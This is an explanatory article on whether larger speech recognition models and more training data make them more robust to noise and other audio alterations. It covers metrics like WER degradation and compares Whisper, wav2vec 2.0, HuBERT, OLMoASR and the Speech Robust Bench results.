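# Do larger models and more training data make speech recognition robust to altered audio?

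## What does it mean for a speech recogniser to be robust?

Automatic speech recognition (ASR) is software that turns recorded speech into text. Voice assistants, dictation programs, in-car controls and transcription services use it, and nearly all of it now consists of neural networks trained on large collections of recordings. These systems make few mistakes when someone reads aloud in a quiet room, but they make more when a fan is running, the room echoes, or a phone line removes the high frequencies. A recogniser is robust to the extent that changes like these, which leave the words intelligible to a listener, add few errors to its transcripts.

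Researchers usually describe a speech recogniser by the size of its network and the hours of audio used to train it. They count those hours in several ways and measure robustness in several more, so without careful definitions it is hard to discuss whether size or hours predicts robustness.

### From audio to text

A digital recording is a long list of air-pressure measurements, typically 16,000 per second in speech recognition. Whisper, a family of models from OpenAI, uses a common method to turn these measurements into text, described by Radford, Kim and colleagues (2022) in *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision*. The software cuts the audio into 30-second pieces. Every 10 milliseconds, it computes the energy in each of 80 frequency bands over a 25-millisecond window. The result is a spectrogram, a kind of picture of the sound. A first network, the encoder, converts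 the spectrogram into a sequence of vectors (lists of numbers) that describe each moment in the context of the sounds around it. A second network, the decoder, produces text from those vectors. Some other models take the raw measurements as input instead of a spectrogram.

The encoder's output has many more time steps than the transcript has letters, so every recogniser needs a method for aligning the two. *Automatic Speech Recognition in the Modern Era* (Tabrej, Deb and colleagues, 2025) describes three such methods.

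Connectionist temporal classification (CTC) is the simplest. At each time step the network outputs either a letter or a "blank", and a fixed rule then merges repeated letters and deletes the blanks. For example, "CC-A-TT" becomes "CAT", where each hyphen is a blank. A blank between two identical letters keeps them from being merged, so the double L in "HELLO" survives. The network chooses each letter without reference to its other choices, so it has no explicit model of which words tend to follow which. Developers often add a separate language model to supply one.

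In a sequence-to-sequence model such as Whisper, the decoder produces text one piece at a time, and each piece depends on both the audio and the text so far. This builds knowledge of likely wording into the recogniser. It also makes decoding slower and leaves the model prone to producing text for audio that contains no speech, which *Less is More* (Puvvada, Żelasko and colleagues, 2024) calls hallucination.

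The recurrent neural network transducer (RNN-T) combines features of both. It steps through the audio and outputs either a piece of text or a blank at each point. A blank moves it to the next time step. A small extra network supplies information about the text so far. The RNN-T can work without the rest of the recording, so it suits live transcription.

### What "size" and "hours" count

A network's parameters are the adjustable numbers inside it, and "model size" means how many it has. During training, software runs the network on an example, measures the error in the output, and adjusts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have reduced that error. It repeats this for every recording in the collection, often several times. The smallest Whisper model has 39 million parameters, in four encoder layers and four decoder layers. The largest has 1,550 million, in 32 encoder layers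 and 32 decoder layers, all of them wider. Models of the same size can distribute their parameters differently, since nearly all of a CTC model is encoder, while a sequence-to-sequence model may use almost half of its parameters to produce text.

Training hours are much less uniform, and the most expensive are those with a careful human transcript. LibriSpeech, a standard collection of audiobook recordings, has 960 hours of transcribed speech, and Radford and colleagues say a typical academic dataset has about 1,000.

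In weak supervision, developers collect audio from the web with whatever transcripts accompany it, filter out the worst pairs, and accept that many of the rest contain mistakes. Whisper was trained on 680,000 hours of this kind of data.

Self-supervised pre-training needs no transcripts. The best-known example is wav2vec 2.0, a family of models from Facebook AI. In *wav2vec 2.0*, Baevski, Zhou and colleagues (2020) hid short stretches of each recording and trained the network to pick out the right description of each hidden stretch from among several wrong ones. They then trained the model to output letters, using anything from ten minutes to 960 hours of transcribed speech. The training data for a model described as using "60,000 hours" of audio can therefore include less than a thousand hours of transcribed speech.

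Pseudo-labelling is also used, where an existing recogniser writes the transcripts that a new one learns from. Hsu, Bolte and colleagues (2021) point out in *HuBERT* that the student model merely mimics a teacher whose own data were limited. The practice can quickly inflate the number of training hours. According to OpenAI's *whisper large v3* model card, that later version of Whisper learned from 1 million hours of weakly labelled audio plus 4 million hours that its predecessor had transcribed.

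Even one model's total training hours can combine different kinds of data. Of Whisper's original 680,000 hours, 117,000 are in 96 languages other than English, and another 125,000 pair foreign speech with an English translation. That leaves about 438,000 hours of English speech with English text, a little under two thirds. Speech recognition makes up a smaller share of the data for Canary-1B-v2, a 2025 model from the chip maker NVIDIA. Sekoyan, Koluguri and colleagues (2025), in *Canary-1B-v2 & Parakeet-TDT-0.6B-v3*, report 1.7 million hours of training data, but only about 660,000 of those are for speech recognition. Most of the remainder pairs speech with a translation. One block of 480,000 translation hours comes from fewer than 300,000 hours of English recordings, so some recordings must be counted more than once.

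An hour count also doesn't show how many times the model went through the data during training. Whisper made two to three passes through its data. NVIDIA's first Parakeet models, which were trained on far fewer hours, made several hundred.

### Five model families

A model family is a set of models of different sizes that share a design and most of their training data. Comparisons within a family come closest to isolating the effect of size, while comparisons between families mix that effect with the effects of everything else in the table below.

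| Family | Parameters (millions) | Training hours | Kind of training | Output design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper | 39, 74, 244, 769, 1,550 | 680,000 | Weak supervision | Sequence-to-sequence |
| wav2vec 2.0 | 95, 317 | 960 or 53,200 untranscribed, then up to 960 transcribed | Self-supervised pre-training | CTC |
| HuBERT | 95, 317, 964 | 960 or 60,000 untranscribed, then up to 960 transcribed | Self-supervised pre-training | CTC |
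| Canary | 1,000 | 86,000 | Transcribed speech, plus machine-made translations | Sequence-to-sequence |
| Parakeet (first four models) | 600, 1,100 | 64,000 (1,100-million CTC model) | Transcribed speech | CTC or RNN-T |

HuBERT has nearly the same architecture as wav2vec 2.0 and differs mainly in its pre-training task. Hsu and colleagues first used an algorithm to sort short slices of sound into a few hundred clusters, then trained the network to predict which cluster each hidden slice belonged to. Both families of models learned from tens of thousands of hours of volunteers reading audiobooks, which cover a narrow range of speech.

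Puvvada and colleagues at NVIDIA built the first Canary model to show that a recogniser could work without web-scale data. They trained it on 86,000 hours of speech in English, German, Spanish and French, from public and in-house collections. Its encoder has about 0.6 billion parameters and its decoder 0.4 billion.

The first four Parakeet models, from NVIDIA and Suno.ai, transcribe only English and come in two sizes, with either CTC or RNN-T output. According to NVIDIA's model card *Parakeet CTC 1.1B (en)*, the training data totals 64,000 hours, of which 40,000 are private, so outsiders cannot check what kinds of noise or rooms they contain. A later model, Parakeet-TDT-0.6B-v3, covers 25 European languages and was trained on the 660,000 hours of speech recognition data that Sekoyan and colleagues describe.

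### Altering the audio

A perturbation is a change to the audio that should leave the words recognisable. Testers take clean recordings, apply the change by software at a stated severity, and run the recogniser on the result. For added noise, severity is the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR), the level of the speech relative to the noise in decibels:

SNR = 20 × log₁₀(speech amplitude ÷ noise amplitude)

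*Speech Robust Bench* (Shah, Solans Noguero and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark that covers many kinds of perturbation, uses noise at signal-to-noise ratios of 30, 20, 10 and 0 dB. At 20 dB the speech has ten times the amplitude of the noise, and at 0 dB the two are equal in amplitude.

Other perturbations need other scales. Resampling changes how many measurements per second a recording has, and a lower rate removes high frequencies. At the harshest level in Speech Robust Bench, one eighth of the original rate, a recording that began with 16,000 measurements per second keeps 2,000 and loses everything above 1,000 Hz. To add reverberation, testers combine clean speech with a room impulse response (RIR), a recording or simulation of how a particular room reflects sound. Severity is the time the reflections take to die away, which ranges from about a quarter of a second to 1.33 seconds in the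 benchmark's simulated rooms. Level 3 on one of these scales need not be as hard as level 3 on another, which makes it difficult to average results across perturbations.

All of these are what *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) calls common corruptions, damage that occurs without anyone intending it. The paper distinguishes them from worst-case adversarial perturbations, which an attacker computes to make a model fail.

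Testers can also use unaltered recordings from an unfamiliar source, such as meetings or telephone calls. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) call the equivalent change in images a natural distribution shift, as opposed to a synthetic one, in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*. This kind of test is closer to real use, but speakers, microphones, vocabulary and background noise all change at once, so testers cannot tell from a bad score which change caused it.

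### Counting the errors

The basic measure is word error rate (WER). Software aligns the recogniser's output with a correct transcript and finds the smallest number of word changes that separates the two:

WER = 100 × (substituted + missing + added words) ÷ words actually spoken

Suppose someone says "the last train to Leeds leaves at ten past nine" and the recogniser outputs "the very last train to leads leaves at ten nine". It added "very", replaced "Leeds" with "leads" and dropped "past". Three errors in ten spoken words give a WER of 30%. For a whole test set, researchers normally add up all the errors and divide by the total number of words spoken, so long recordings count for more than short ones.

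WER can exceed 100%, because a model can add any number of words. A model that outputs seven wrong words for a three-word recording has a WER of 233%. WER also counts a missing "not" the same as a missing "the", and it counts harmless differences of style, such as "do not" for "don't", as errors unless someone standardises both texts first. Radford and colleagues found that standardisation cut the WER on several datasets by up to half, usually because of a quirk in how the reference transcripts were written. They warn that their standardising rules could favour Whisper's style of transcription. WERs from papers that use different rules cannot safely be compared.

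### From error to degradation

WER on altered audio mixes two things, how good the recogniser was to begin with and how much the alteration hurt it. WER degradation (WERD) isolates the second by subtraction:

WERD = WER on altered audio − WER on clean audio

WERD is measured in percentage points. A low WERD doesn't guarantee a usable system, since a recogniser that gets every word wrong on both clean and altered audio has a WERD of zero.

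To average over many perturbations, researchers need some allowance for difficulty. Shah and colleagues made that allowance in two different ways. In the first version of their benchmark (March 2024), they used normalised WER (NWER), with the older recogniser DeepSpeech as the baseline:

NWER = the model's WER ÷ the baseline's WER on the same altered audio

If DeepSpeech gets 20% of words wrong in light noise and 80% in heavy noise, a model that gets 10% and 40% wrong has an NWER of 0.5 in both. An error in easy conditions therefore raises the score more than an error in hard ones. The idea comes from image recognition, where *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Surface Variations* (2018) used an older network, AlexNet, as the baseline. One weakness is that if DeepSpeech is unusually bad at one perturbation, every other model looks good on it. NWER also doesn't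 subtract a model's error rate on clean speech, so a model that is more accurate on clean speech can get a better score without being more robust.

The published version (2025) uses normalised WER degradation (NWERD) instead, which Shah and colleagues report as a percentage:

NWERD = 100 × WERD ÷ Q

Q estimates how much the perturbation harms speech quality. It comes from PESQ, which uses signal processing, and DNSMOS, which uses neural networks. Both programs predict how human listeners would rate a recording. Under white noise at 0 dB, Q is about 101, so a 10-point rise in WER gives an NWERD of roughly 10%. After the mildest resampling, Q is about 14, and the same rise gives an NWERD of 69%.

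Weights this uneven can reverse a ranking. For example, one model's WER might rise by 2 points under a mild perturbation and 20 under a severe one, while another's rises by 6 and 14. The second model has the lower average WERD, 10 points against 11. But if Q is 20 for the mild perturbation and 100 for the severe one, the first model has the lower average NWERD, 15% against 22%.

Q is also a questionable measure of difficulty for some perturbations. Shah and colleagues report a PESQ-derived penalty of 85.7 for speech slowed to seven eighths of its normal speed, almost the same as the 86.1 for white noise as loud as the voice, though most listeners would easily follow the slowed speech. PESQ compares the altered recording with the original, which probably explains why it penalises a change of timing so heavily. The DNSMOS-derived penalties are much further apart, at 17.6 and 117.3 respectively.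 Q's zero point is also arbitrary, because Shah and colleagues rescale the scores to a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 25. A Q of zero therefore means damage two standard deviations below average, which may still be some damage.

Effective robustness tackles a different problem. Taori and colleagues illustrate it with two image classifiers. The first gets 80% of familiar images right and 75% of unfamiliar ones; the second gets 90% and 76%. Ranked by accuracy on unfamiliar images, the second wins, although it lost 14 points and the first lost only 5. Taori and colleagues' remedy is to ask how well a model with a given familiar accuracy usually does on the unfamiliar data. They fit a curve, β, through the results of many ordinary models and measure each model's distance from it:

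effective robustness = accuracy on unfamiliar data − β(accuracy on familiar data)

A model on the curve has an effective robustness of zero. Because a lower word error rate (WER) is better, a speech recogniser's score is the WER that the curve predicts minus its actual WER. If recognisers with 3% WER on familiar speech usually reach 20% on unfamiliar speech, one that goes from 3% to 12% has an effective robustness of 8 points. A training method can raise this score while making the model worse on both kinds of data, so Taori and colleagues also report relative robustness, which is how much the method changes accuracy on the unfamiliar data.

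Radford and colleagues applied the measure to speech, using LibriSpeech as the familiar dataset and 12 others as the unfamiliar ones. LibriSpeech is familiar to models that trained on it, but Whisper's developers did not use its training set. Whisper therefore has no advantage from that training to lose on the other datasets, which may account for some of its effective robustness.

### When the metrics disagree

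Model A has a WER of 2% on clean audio and 6% on altered audio. Model B has 4% and 7%. A makes fewer mistakes in both conditions, but its WER rises by 4 points on altered audio, while B's rises by 3. The table adds the other metrics, using invented but plausible values: the baseline recogniser has a WER of 20% on the altered audio, Q is 50, and ordinary models with clean WERs of 2% and 4% usually reach 5% and 9% on the altered audio.

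| Metric | Model A | Model B | Ahead | Practical question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WER on altered audio | 6% | 7% | A | How many mistakes will users see in these conditions? |
| WERD | 4 points | 3 points | B | How much worse will transcripts get when conditions turn bad? |
| NWER | 0.30 | 0.35 | A | Over many conditions, how does the error compare with an older system's? |
| NWERD | 8% | 6% | B | Over many conditions, how much accuracy goes for a given loss of sound quality? |
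| Effective robustness | −1 point | +2 points | B | Does the model cope better than its clean accuracy would predict? |

NWER divides every model's WER on a given perturbation by the same number, and NWERD does the same to WERD, so neither changes how models rank on a single perturbation. The rankings can differ only when scores are averaged across perturbations. The ranking by effective robustness depends on the curve. If ordinary models with the same clean scores as A and B usually reached 8% and 8.5%, A would be 2 points better than expected and B 1.5, so A would rank higher.

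Someone choosing software to transcribe calls from a noisy depot should pick A, because they need the fewest wrong words. An engineer testing whether a training method protects against noise would find WERD or effective robustness more useful, and might reasonably study B.

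## Why would more training data be expected to bring robustness?

In 2020 most researchers still trained a speech recogniser on one dataset and tested it on other recordings from the same dataset, so the tests rarely included unfamiliar audio. In *Rethinking Evaluation in ASR*, Likhomanenko, Xu and colleagues (2020) tested how well such models worked on other datasets. They trained one network design, with 270 million parameters, separately on each of five public English datasets, and also trained a joint model on all five. They then tested every model on two sources that none had trained on: dinner-party conversations in people's homes (the CHiME-6 dataset) and social-media videos from Facebook's own collection.

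| Training data | Hours | WER, dinner parties | WER, noisy videos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newspaper text read aloud (WSJ) | 82 | 95.8% | 73.1% |
| TED talks | 452 | 70.5% | 32.0% |
| Volunteers reading Wikipedia sentences (Common Voice) | 693 | 77.9% | 70.5% |
| Audiobooks (LibriSpeech) | 960 | 79.6% | 37.6% |
| Telephone conversations | 2,300 | 67.0% | 33.8% |
| All five | 4,500 | 56.9% | 22.4% |
| All five, then more training with added noise and echo | 4,500 | 51.7% | 21.5% |

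The joint model, trained on the pooled data, beat every single-dataset model on both tests. Even on clean LibriSpeech, its WER was 2.5%, compared with 2.7% for the model trained only on LibriSpeech. On the noisy videos, its WER came within about three points of the 19.1% achieved by a model trained on 5,000 hours of similar videos.

The number of hours doesn't reliably predict the single-dataset results, though. Training on TED talks gave better results than training on twice as many hours of audiobooks, and Common Voice was close to useless for video. Likhomanenko and colleagues admit that it is difficult to separate a dataset's size from its similarity to the test. Their joint model had both the most hours and the most kinds of speech. They also found two large improvements that needed little or no extra speech. Mixing noise and echo into the existing recordings cut the dinner-party WER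 by five points, and further training on an hour of transcribed video brought the joint model's WER on noisy videos to 19.2%, level with the 5,000-hour model.

### Whisper and the move to web audio

Two years later Radford and colleagues cited this result as a reason to use much more training data. The good public datasets added up to only a few thousand hours, so they collected transcribed audio from the web instead.

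The best models had reached a WER of 1.4% on LibriSpeech's clean recordings, well below an earlier estimate of 5.8% for people. Yet models that matched a human listener on LibriSpeech made roughly twice as many errors as that listener on other datasets. Radford and colleagues suspected that the comparison on LibriSpeech was uneven, because the models had trained on hundreds of hours of similar recordings and the person had not. The models had probably learned patterns that only worked on LibriSpeech. A recogniser trained on very broad data, and never on the training portion of a test dataset, ought to behave more like the person.

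"Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision" compared Whisper Large V2 with a large wav2vec 2.0 model trained on LibriSpeech. Both got 2.7% of words wrong on the clean LibriSpeech test. On 13 other test sets, wav2vec 2.0 had an average error rate of 29.3% and Whisper 12.8%. Whisper's advantage was smallest on LibriSpeech's harder recordings, where it made 16% fewer errors. It made 61% fewer on CHiME-6 and 70% fewer on Common Voice.

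Radford and colleagues chose that model for comparison because its clean score matched Whisper's, but their appendix includes a stronger one. This other version of wav2vec 2.0, pre-trained on a wider mix of speech, scores 2.6% on clean LibriSpeech and averages 23.7% on the same 13 sets. Whisper's lead over it is 10.9 points rather than 16.5, which is still large.

Whisper's size doesn't explain the lead either. The smallest Whisper model, with 39 million parameters, had a word error rate of 6.7% on clean LibriSpeech, much worse than the LibriSpeech models, but it was about level with the best of them on the other datasets. The LibriSpeech models included the largest HuBERT, which has 25 times as many parameters.

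The second experiment is closer to a test of perturbations. Radford and colleagues added white noise or the chatter of a crowded pub to the clean LibriSpeech recordings at a range of levels, then tested Whisper and 14 other models on them. Twelve of the 14 had been trained on LibriSpeech. The other two, from NVIDIA, had been trained on a mixture of datasets that included it. According to NVIDIA's *STT En Conformer-CTC Large* model card, one of these two has about 120 million parameters and was trained on 24,500 hours of English speech.

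At a signal-to-noise ratio of 40 dB, where the speech has 100 times the amplitude of the noise, many models beat Whisper, roughly as their WERs without noise would predict (1.5% and 2.1% for the NVIDIA models and 1.9% for the largest HuBERT, against 2.7% for Whisper). All of them got worse quickly as the noise rose. In pub noise at ratios below 10 dB, where the speech has less than about three times the amplitude of the noise, Whisper had the lowest WER. The models that had beaten Whisper at 40 dB therefore lost more accuracy than Whisper did, so Whisper did better than them on both WER and WER degradation in heavy noise. The experiment covers two kinds of noise and one kind of speech, without reverberation or resampling.

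### The coverage argument

The usual explanation for these results is that more training data covers more recording conditions. During training, a network changes only in response to its errors on the training recordings. If those all come from quiet rooms and decent microphones, the network can learn to depend on details that a phone line removes, such as the high-frequency hiss that helps to tell "s" from "f". Training doesn't correct this dependence, because it causes no errors until the network has to transcribe something like a phone call. Web audio includes phone calls, as well as recordings made in kitchens and lecture halls, on cheap headsets, and with music in the background. A network trained to transcribe all of this needs cues that survive in most of it, and fewer of the conditions it encounters later will be new.

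Radford and colleagues trusted this enough to train the original Whisper models without data augmentation, the common practice of altering the training audio. They trained Large V2, the version compared with wav2vec 2.0, for longer and with some augmentation. But the original large model has an average word error rate of 12.2% across LibriSpeech and the 13 other test sets, and V2 averages 12.1%, so the longer training and augmentation can't account for much of Whisper's lead.

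Strictly, this is an argument for more varied data. Another 10,000 hours from the same audiobook readers would add few new rooms or microphones. Larger collections of web audio, however, usually include more speakers and more places, so people who make the argument tend to mention scale and diversity together. Tabrej and colleagues, for example, suggest that the two combined can substitute for carefully curated data.

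*Whisper-AT* (Gong, Khurana and colleagues, 2023) offers some evidence about what a network gains from such audio. When LibriSpeech was mixed with 50 types of everyday sound, Whisper was again more robust than its rivals, and even its 74-million-parameter version beat the 964-million-parameter HuBERT. A simple classifier working from Whisper's internal vectors could also identify the background sound, naming the right one of the 50 90.2% of the time, against 82.2% with HuBERT's vectors. This information lasted to the end of Whisper's encoder but faded in the deeper layers of the other models. Whisper therefore does not fit engineers' common assumption that a robust recogniser filters noise out early, leaving an internal description of the speech alone.

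Gong and colleagues conclude that Whisper encodes the type of noise and uses that information to transcribe the speech. When they compared individual sounds, they found that Whisper generally transcribed speech poorly over sounds that the classifier could not identify from Whisper's vectors. Some sounds that the classifier could identify also ruined the transcript, often because they overlapped heavily with speech. These results fit the coverage argument well, since a network is unlikely to compensate for a noise it has never learned to distinguish. However, this is a correlation, and the experiment didn't vary the training data.

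### OLMoASR, an open retest

OpenAI never released Whisper's training data, so for *OLMoASR*, Ngo, Deitke and colleagues (2025) built a public collection on the same scale and trained Whisper's network design on it. They began with 3 million hours of English audio from the web and 17 million transcripts. Cutting the recordings into segments left 2.4 million hours, and removing those where the audio or the text was not in English left 2 million.

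Many of the remaining transcripts were bad. Some came from older speech recognisers, and others were out of sync with the audio or belonged to a different recording. Ngo and colleagues tried several filters. For each one, they trained a 39-million-parameter model on the data that passed and averaged its WER over 14 test sets.

| What the filter removed | Hours left | Average WER |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing beyond non-English material | 2,010,000 | 37.2% |
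| Transcripts mostly in capitals or mostly in lower case | 1,368,000 | 32.4% |
| Transcripts with repeated lines | 1,208,000 | 22.7% |
| Repeated lines, and mostly capitals | 1,140,000 | 21.9% |
| Repeated lines, and mostly capitals or lower case | 944,000 | 22.6% |
| Text that differed too much from a machine transcript | 909,000 | 20.7% |

Capitals and repeated lines are signs of automatic captions. The last filter compares each uploaded transcript with a new machine-made one. The machine makes mistakes, but it transcribes the right recording, so a large mismatch usually means the uploaded text is wrong. Ngo and colleagues used the filters for repeated lines, capitals and mismatches to make the final dataset. They also removed near-duplicates, about 3% of the transcripts, and 286 transcripts that shared a ten-token run with TED-LIUM, one of the test sets. About 1 million hours remained.

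Discarding more than half of the audio cut the error rate by as much as 16.5 points. Ngo and colleagues also varied the amount of filtered data, from 50,000 hours to the full million, while holding constant the total audio that a 74-million-parameter model processed. That twentyfold increase lowered the average WER by only 2.1 points, though they note that a larger model might have gained more. Data quality seems to have mattered more than scale in these experiments, although Ai2, the institute that released the models, says that "data quality is as important as scale".

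The models come in Whisper's five sizes, from 39 million to 1,550 million parameters. Most trained on 440,000 hours of the filtered data, and a second version of the largest (large-v2) trained on 680,000 hours. According to the published settings, they processed as much audio in total as the original Whisper models did, about 268 million 30-second segments.

Ngo and colleagues used one familiar test, LibriSpeech, and five unfamiliar ones. Two of the five are AMI meeting recordings, one from headsets and one from a single distant microphone. The others are Common Voice, CHiME-6 and CORAAL, a set of interviews with speakers of African American English. The table gives WERs for some of the models they list. For models that learned from untranscribed audio first, the hours include that audio.

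| Model | Parameters (millions) | Training hours | LibriSpeech clean | AMI headset | AMI distant | Common Voice | CHiME-6 | CORAAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| wav2vec 2.0 Large | 317 | 960 | 2.7 | 37.0 | 67.6 | 29.9 | 65.8 | 35.6 |
| HuBERT X-Large | 964 | 60,000 | 1.9 | 33.3 | 58.9 | 19.8 | 58.5 | 31.5 |
| NVIDIA Conformer-CTC Large | 120 | 24,500 | 2.1 | 15.9 | 39.9 | 7.4 | 30.5 | 13.5 |
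| OLMoASR tiny | 39 | 440,000 | 5.1 | 24.2 | 55.4 | 25.1 | 45.2 | 25.7 |
| OLMoASR large-v2 | 1,550 | 680,000 | 2.7 | 17.1 | 38.0 | 11.1 | 29.4 | 18.1 |
| Whisper large (original) | 1,550 | 680,000 | 2.7 | 16.4 | 36.9 | 9.5 | 25.6 | 19.4 |

The CHiME-6 scores here are not comparable with those of Likhomanenko and colleagues, who used distant microphones and noise-reduction software. Radford and colleagues used recordings from microphones that the dinner guests wore.

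OLMoASR reproduces the main Whisper result. Its largest model has the same WER as wav2vec 2.0 Large on clean LibriSpeech but makes 44% to 63% fewer errors on the five unfamiliar sets. Even its smallest model beats HuBERT X-Large on all of these sets except Common Voice. The OLMoASR models also have positive effective robustness.

OLMoASR nearly matches Whisper. Averaged over 14 test sets, the OLMoASR model trained on 680,000 hours has a WER of 12.6%, against 12.2% for the original large Whisper. Ngo and colleagues suggest that tuning their training settings might have closed more of the gap. At every size, though, OLMoASR does worse than Whisper on CHiME-6 and on AMI's distant microphone, the two hardest sets for both families. OpenAI's training data may have included more recordings of that sort, but outsiders can't check.

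### How much of the gain comes from the amount?

Where Whisper beats wav2vec 2.0 Large, the amount of training data is only one of many differences between the models. Whisper was trained on about 700 times as many hours of audio, from far more varied sources. It learned from transcripts throughout, while wav2vec 2.0 first learned from audio alone. Whisper also has a decoder that learns which wording is likely, and Radford and colleagues tested wav2vec 2.0 without a language model, which could have done the same. They suspect that the decoder is partly responsible for Whisper's robustness but say they don't know how much it contributes.

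The results of NVIDIA's Conformer-CTC Large are hard to explain by the amount of training data alone. Its training list on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, includes Common Voice but not AMI, CHiME-6 or CORAAL. On the four test sets from those last three sources, its word error rate averages 25.0%, compared with 24.6% for the original large Whisper. It has a thirteenth of Whisper's parameters and was trained on about an eighteenth as many hours of transcribed English. Its data came from about a dozen collections, including telephone calls, parliamentary speeches and volunteers' recordings, so the result is consistent with the argument that variety matters. It doesn't show that the two models are equally robust to noise, since Whisper made fewer errors than both NVIDIA models in heavy pub noise.

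More training data didn't reliably help Whisper either. Ngo and colleagues report that large-v3, trained on 5 million hours of mostly machine-transcribed audio, has a lower error rate than the original large model on AMI's distant microphone (34.2% versus 36.9%) but a slightly higher one on CHiME-6 (26.8% versus 25.6%).

One of the OLMoASR experiments separates the kind of data from the amount. Ngo and colleagues trained the same 244-million-parameter model on web data and on a mix of academic datasets, using 113,000 hours of each. The web-trained model made fewer errors on average, even though the academic mix included training portions of some of the test sets. Models trained on web data also did better on CHiME-6 and CORAAL, which the academic mix did not include. When they raised the total audio processed to 452,000 hours, by repeating the academic data four times and using new web data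 throughout, the average gap on short recordings shrank to 0.2 points. This is good evidence that web audio has some advantage at equal hours, but weaker evidence that the advantage comes from varied rooms and microphones, because the two collections also differ in speaking style and in how people transcribed them.

The effective-robustness scores also depend on the choice of LibriSpeech as the familiar test, since only some of the models were trained on it. Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data*, measured how much this choice can matter for image classifiers. They compared models trained on ImageNet, a standard labelled dataset, with models trained on captioned images from the web. With ImageNet as the only familiar test, one group of web-trained models averaged 6.0 points of effective robustness.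 When they based the prediction on two familiar tests, one for each source of training data, that average fell to zero. When they used only a test drawn from web images, the ImageNet models appeared more robust.

Whisper's and OLMoASR's developers both used LibriSpeech as their only reference, so their effective-robustness scores may be inflated in the same way. This problem doesn't affect the raw error rates, and someone transcribing a meeting still gets far fewer mistakes from Whisper than from wav2vec 2.0. The correction proposed by Shi and colleagues needs a test set drawn from each model's training data, so it could be used for OLMoASR, whose training data is public, but not for Whisper, whose data is private.

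These datasets also don't isolate any one perturbation. CORAAL, for example, differs from LibriSpeech both in dialect and in being conversation. The two AMI sets come closest to a controlled comparison because they contain the same meetings recorded through different microphones. From headset to distant microphone, WER rises least for the large web-trained models, by 20.5 points for the original large Whisper and 20.9 for the largest OLMoASR. It rises by 25.6 points for HuBERT X-Large and 31.2 for the smallest OLMoASR, which still has a lower WER than HuBERT on the distant microphone, but only because its WER was already much lower on the headset. Moving the microphone away adds echo, background noise and other people's voices together, so even this comparison can't show which of them the large models handle better.

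## Do size and training hours predict robustness across published models?

The published version of Speech Robust Bench is better suited to this question than tests on meetings or telephone calls, because most of its recordings differ from a clean original in only one respect. Shah and colleagues ran it on 23 English speech recognisers, listed each model's size and training hours, and checked whether either was associated with smaller losses of accuracy. They conclude that larger models tend to be more robust and that the amount of training data matters little.

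The first conclusion holds up fairly well. The second is much harder to interpret, mainly because every model trained on more than 85,000 hours is a version of Whisper, and those versions include the smallest models in the study.

### The 114 tests

Most of the English tests start from 5.4 hours of LibriSpeech audiobooks read by 40 people and 3.8 hours of TED talks by 16 speakers. Software then alters these clean recordings in 25 ways, each at four levels of severity.

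| Category | Alterations | Mildest and harshest settings |
|---|---|---|
| White noise | 1 | Signal-to-noise ratio of 30 dB; 0 dB |
| Environmental noise | 6 (four noise collections, music, other people talking) | 30 dB; 0 dB |
| Spatial acoustics | 3 (simulated rooms, real rooms, echo) | Echo after an eighth of a second; after a full second |
| Special effects | 11 (changes of pitch, speed, tempo, bass and treble, plus studio effects such as tremolo) | Speech 1.25 times as fast; twice as fast |
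| Audio processing | 4 (resampling, amplification, low-pass and high-pass filters) | Removing everything above 4,000 Hz; above 500 Hz |

Two kinds of deliberately crafted noise, also at four severities, bring the count to 108. The other six tests are probably the ones without severity levels: accented speech, computer-generated speech, and recordings of dinner parties (CHiME-6) and meetings (AMI), each recorded with both close and distant microphones. The accented speech consists of 640 Common Voice recordings, about a quarter of them by South Asian speakers and another quarter by British speakers. Shah and colleagues kept only recordings with a high predicted sound quality, so that background noise would not be mistaken for an effect of accent.

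Recordings of meetings and dinner parties have no clean version to compare with, so Shah and colleagues subtract the model's word error rate (WER) on clean LibriSpeech from its WER on these recordings. The resulting "degradation" includes the effects of interruptions, casual speech and unfamiliar vocabulary. It also makes models trained on LibriSpeech look less robust, because their WER on clean LibriSpeech is unusually low.

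The overall score averages normalised WER degradation (NWERD) over nine equally weighted categories, so white noise counts as much as the eleven special effects combined. Whisper Large V2 has the best score, 13.0%, followed by the larger Parakeet RNN-T (15.0%), Whisper Medium (15.4%), the larger Parakeet CTC (15.9%) and Canary (17.5%). At the time, Canary ranked first on the Open ASR Leaderboard, a public ranking based on ordinary recordings, and Whisper Large V2 ranked tenth.

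A wide gap separates these five from the models ranked below them. The largest HuBERT model scores 33.5% and Whisper Base 33.6%, although HuBERT has 13 times as many parameters and Whisper Base was trained on about 11 times as many hours. Neither size nor training hours alone predicts their nearly equal scores.

About two thirds of Whisper Large V2's total comes from the dinner parties and meetings, so the overall score is a weaker measure of robustness to artificial perturbations than it seems. The LibriSpeech results in the paper's appendix are more useful for those perturbations. The appendix labels them NWERD, but they are almost certainly plain WER degradation (WERD). For Canary on accented Spanish, for example, the appendix lists 205.0, which matches the WERD of 205% in the paper's text and not the NWERD of 700%. The LibriSpeech figures below are therefore percentage-point increases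 in word error rate, averaged over computer-generated speech and the five categories in the table.

### Two lines through the models

To test the effect of scale, Shah and colleagues plotted each model's WERD against its number of parameters and fitted a straight line. They did the same for training hours, with separate lines for deliberately crafted noise. They used robust regression, which limits how far a few extreme results can pull the line. The benchmark has some very extreme results; for example, SpeechT5, a sequence-to-sequence model with 155 million parameters, has a WERD of 528 points on the distant dinner-party microphones.

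The first line shows lower WERD for models with more parameters, as advocates of large models would expect. For the second line, Shah and colleagues report that more training data "appears to have only a minor influence on robustness". They note that this runs somewhat against the prevailing view, and cite the work on Whisper and on joint training with five datasets as examples of that view.

The paper shows both lines in a figure, but its text doesn't give their slopes or any measure of uncertainty. This is a serious gap for the training-hours line, because "minor" could mean either that the data rule out a large effect or that 23 models are too few to detect one.

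Many of the 23 models are also related, so they provide less evidence than 23 independent models would. Nine are versions of Whisper, four are Parakeets and four are versions of wav2vec 2.0, and models from one developer tend to share strengths and weaknesses. The line for hours also does not adjust for model size, even though some of the models with the most data are tiny, and the line for size does not adjust for differences in data.

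### Large and small models from the same family

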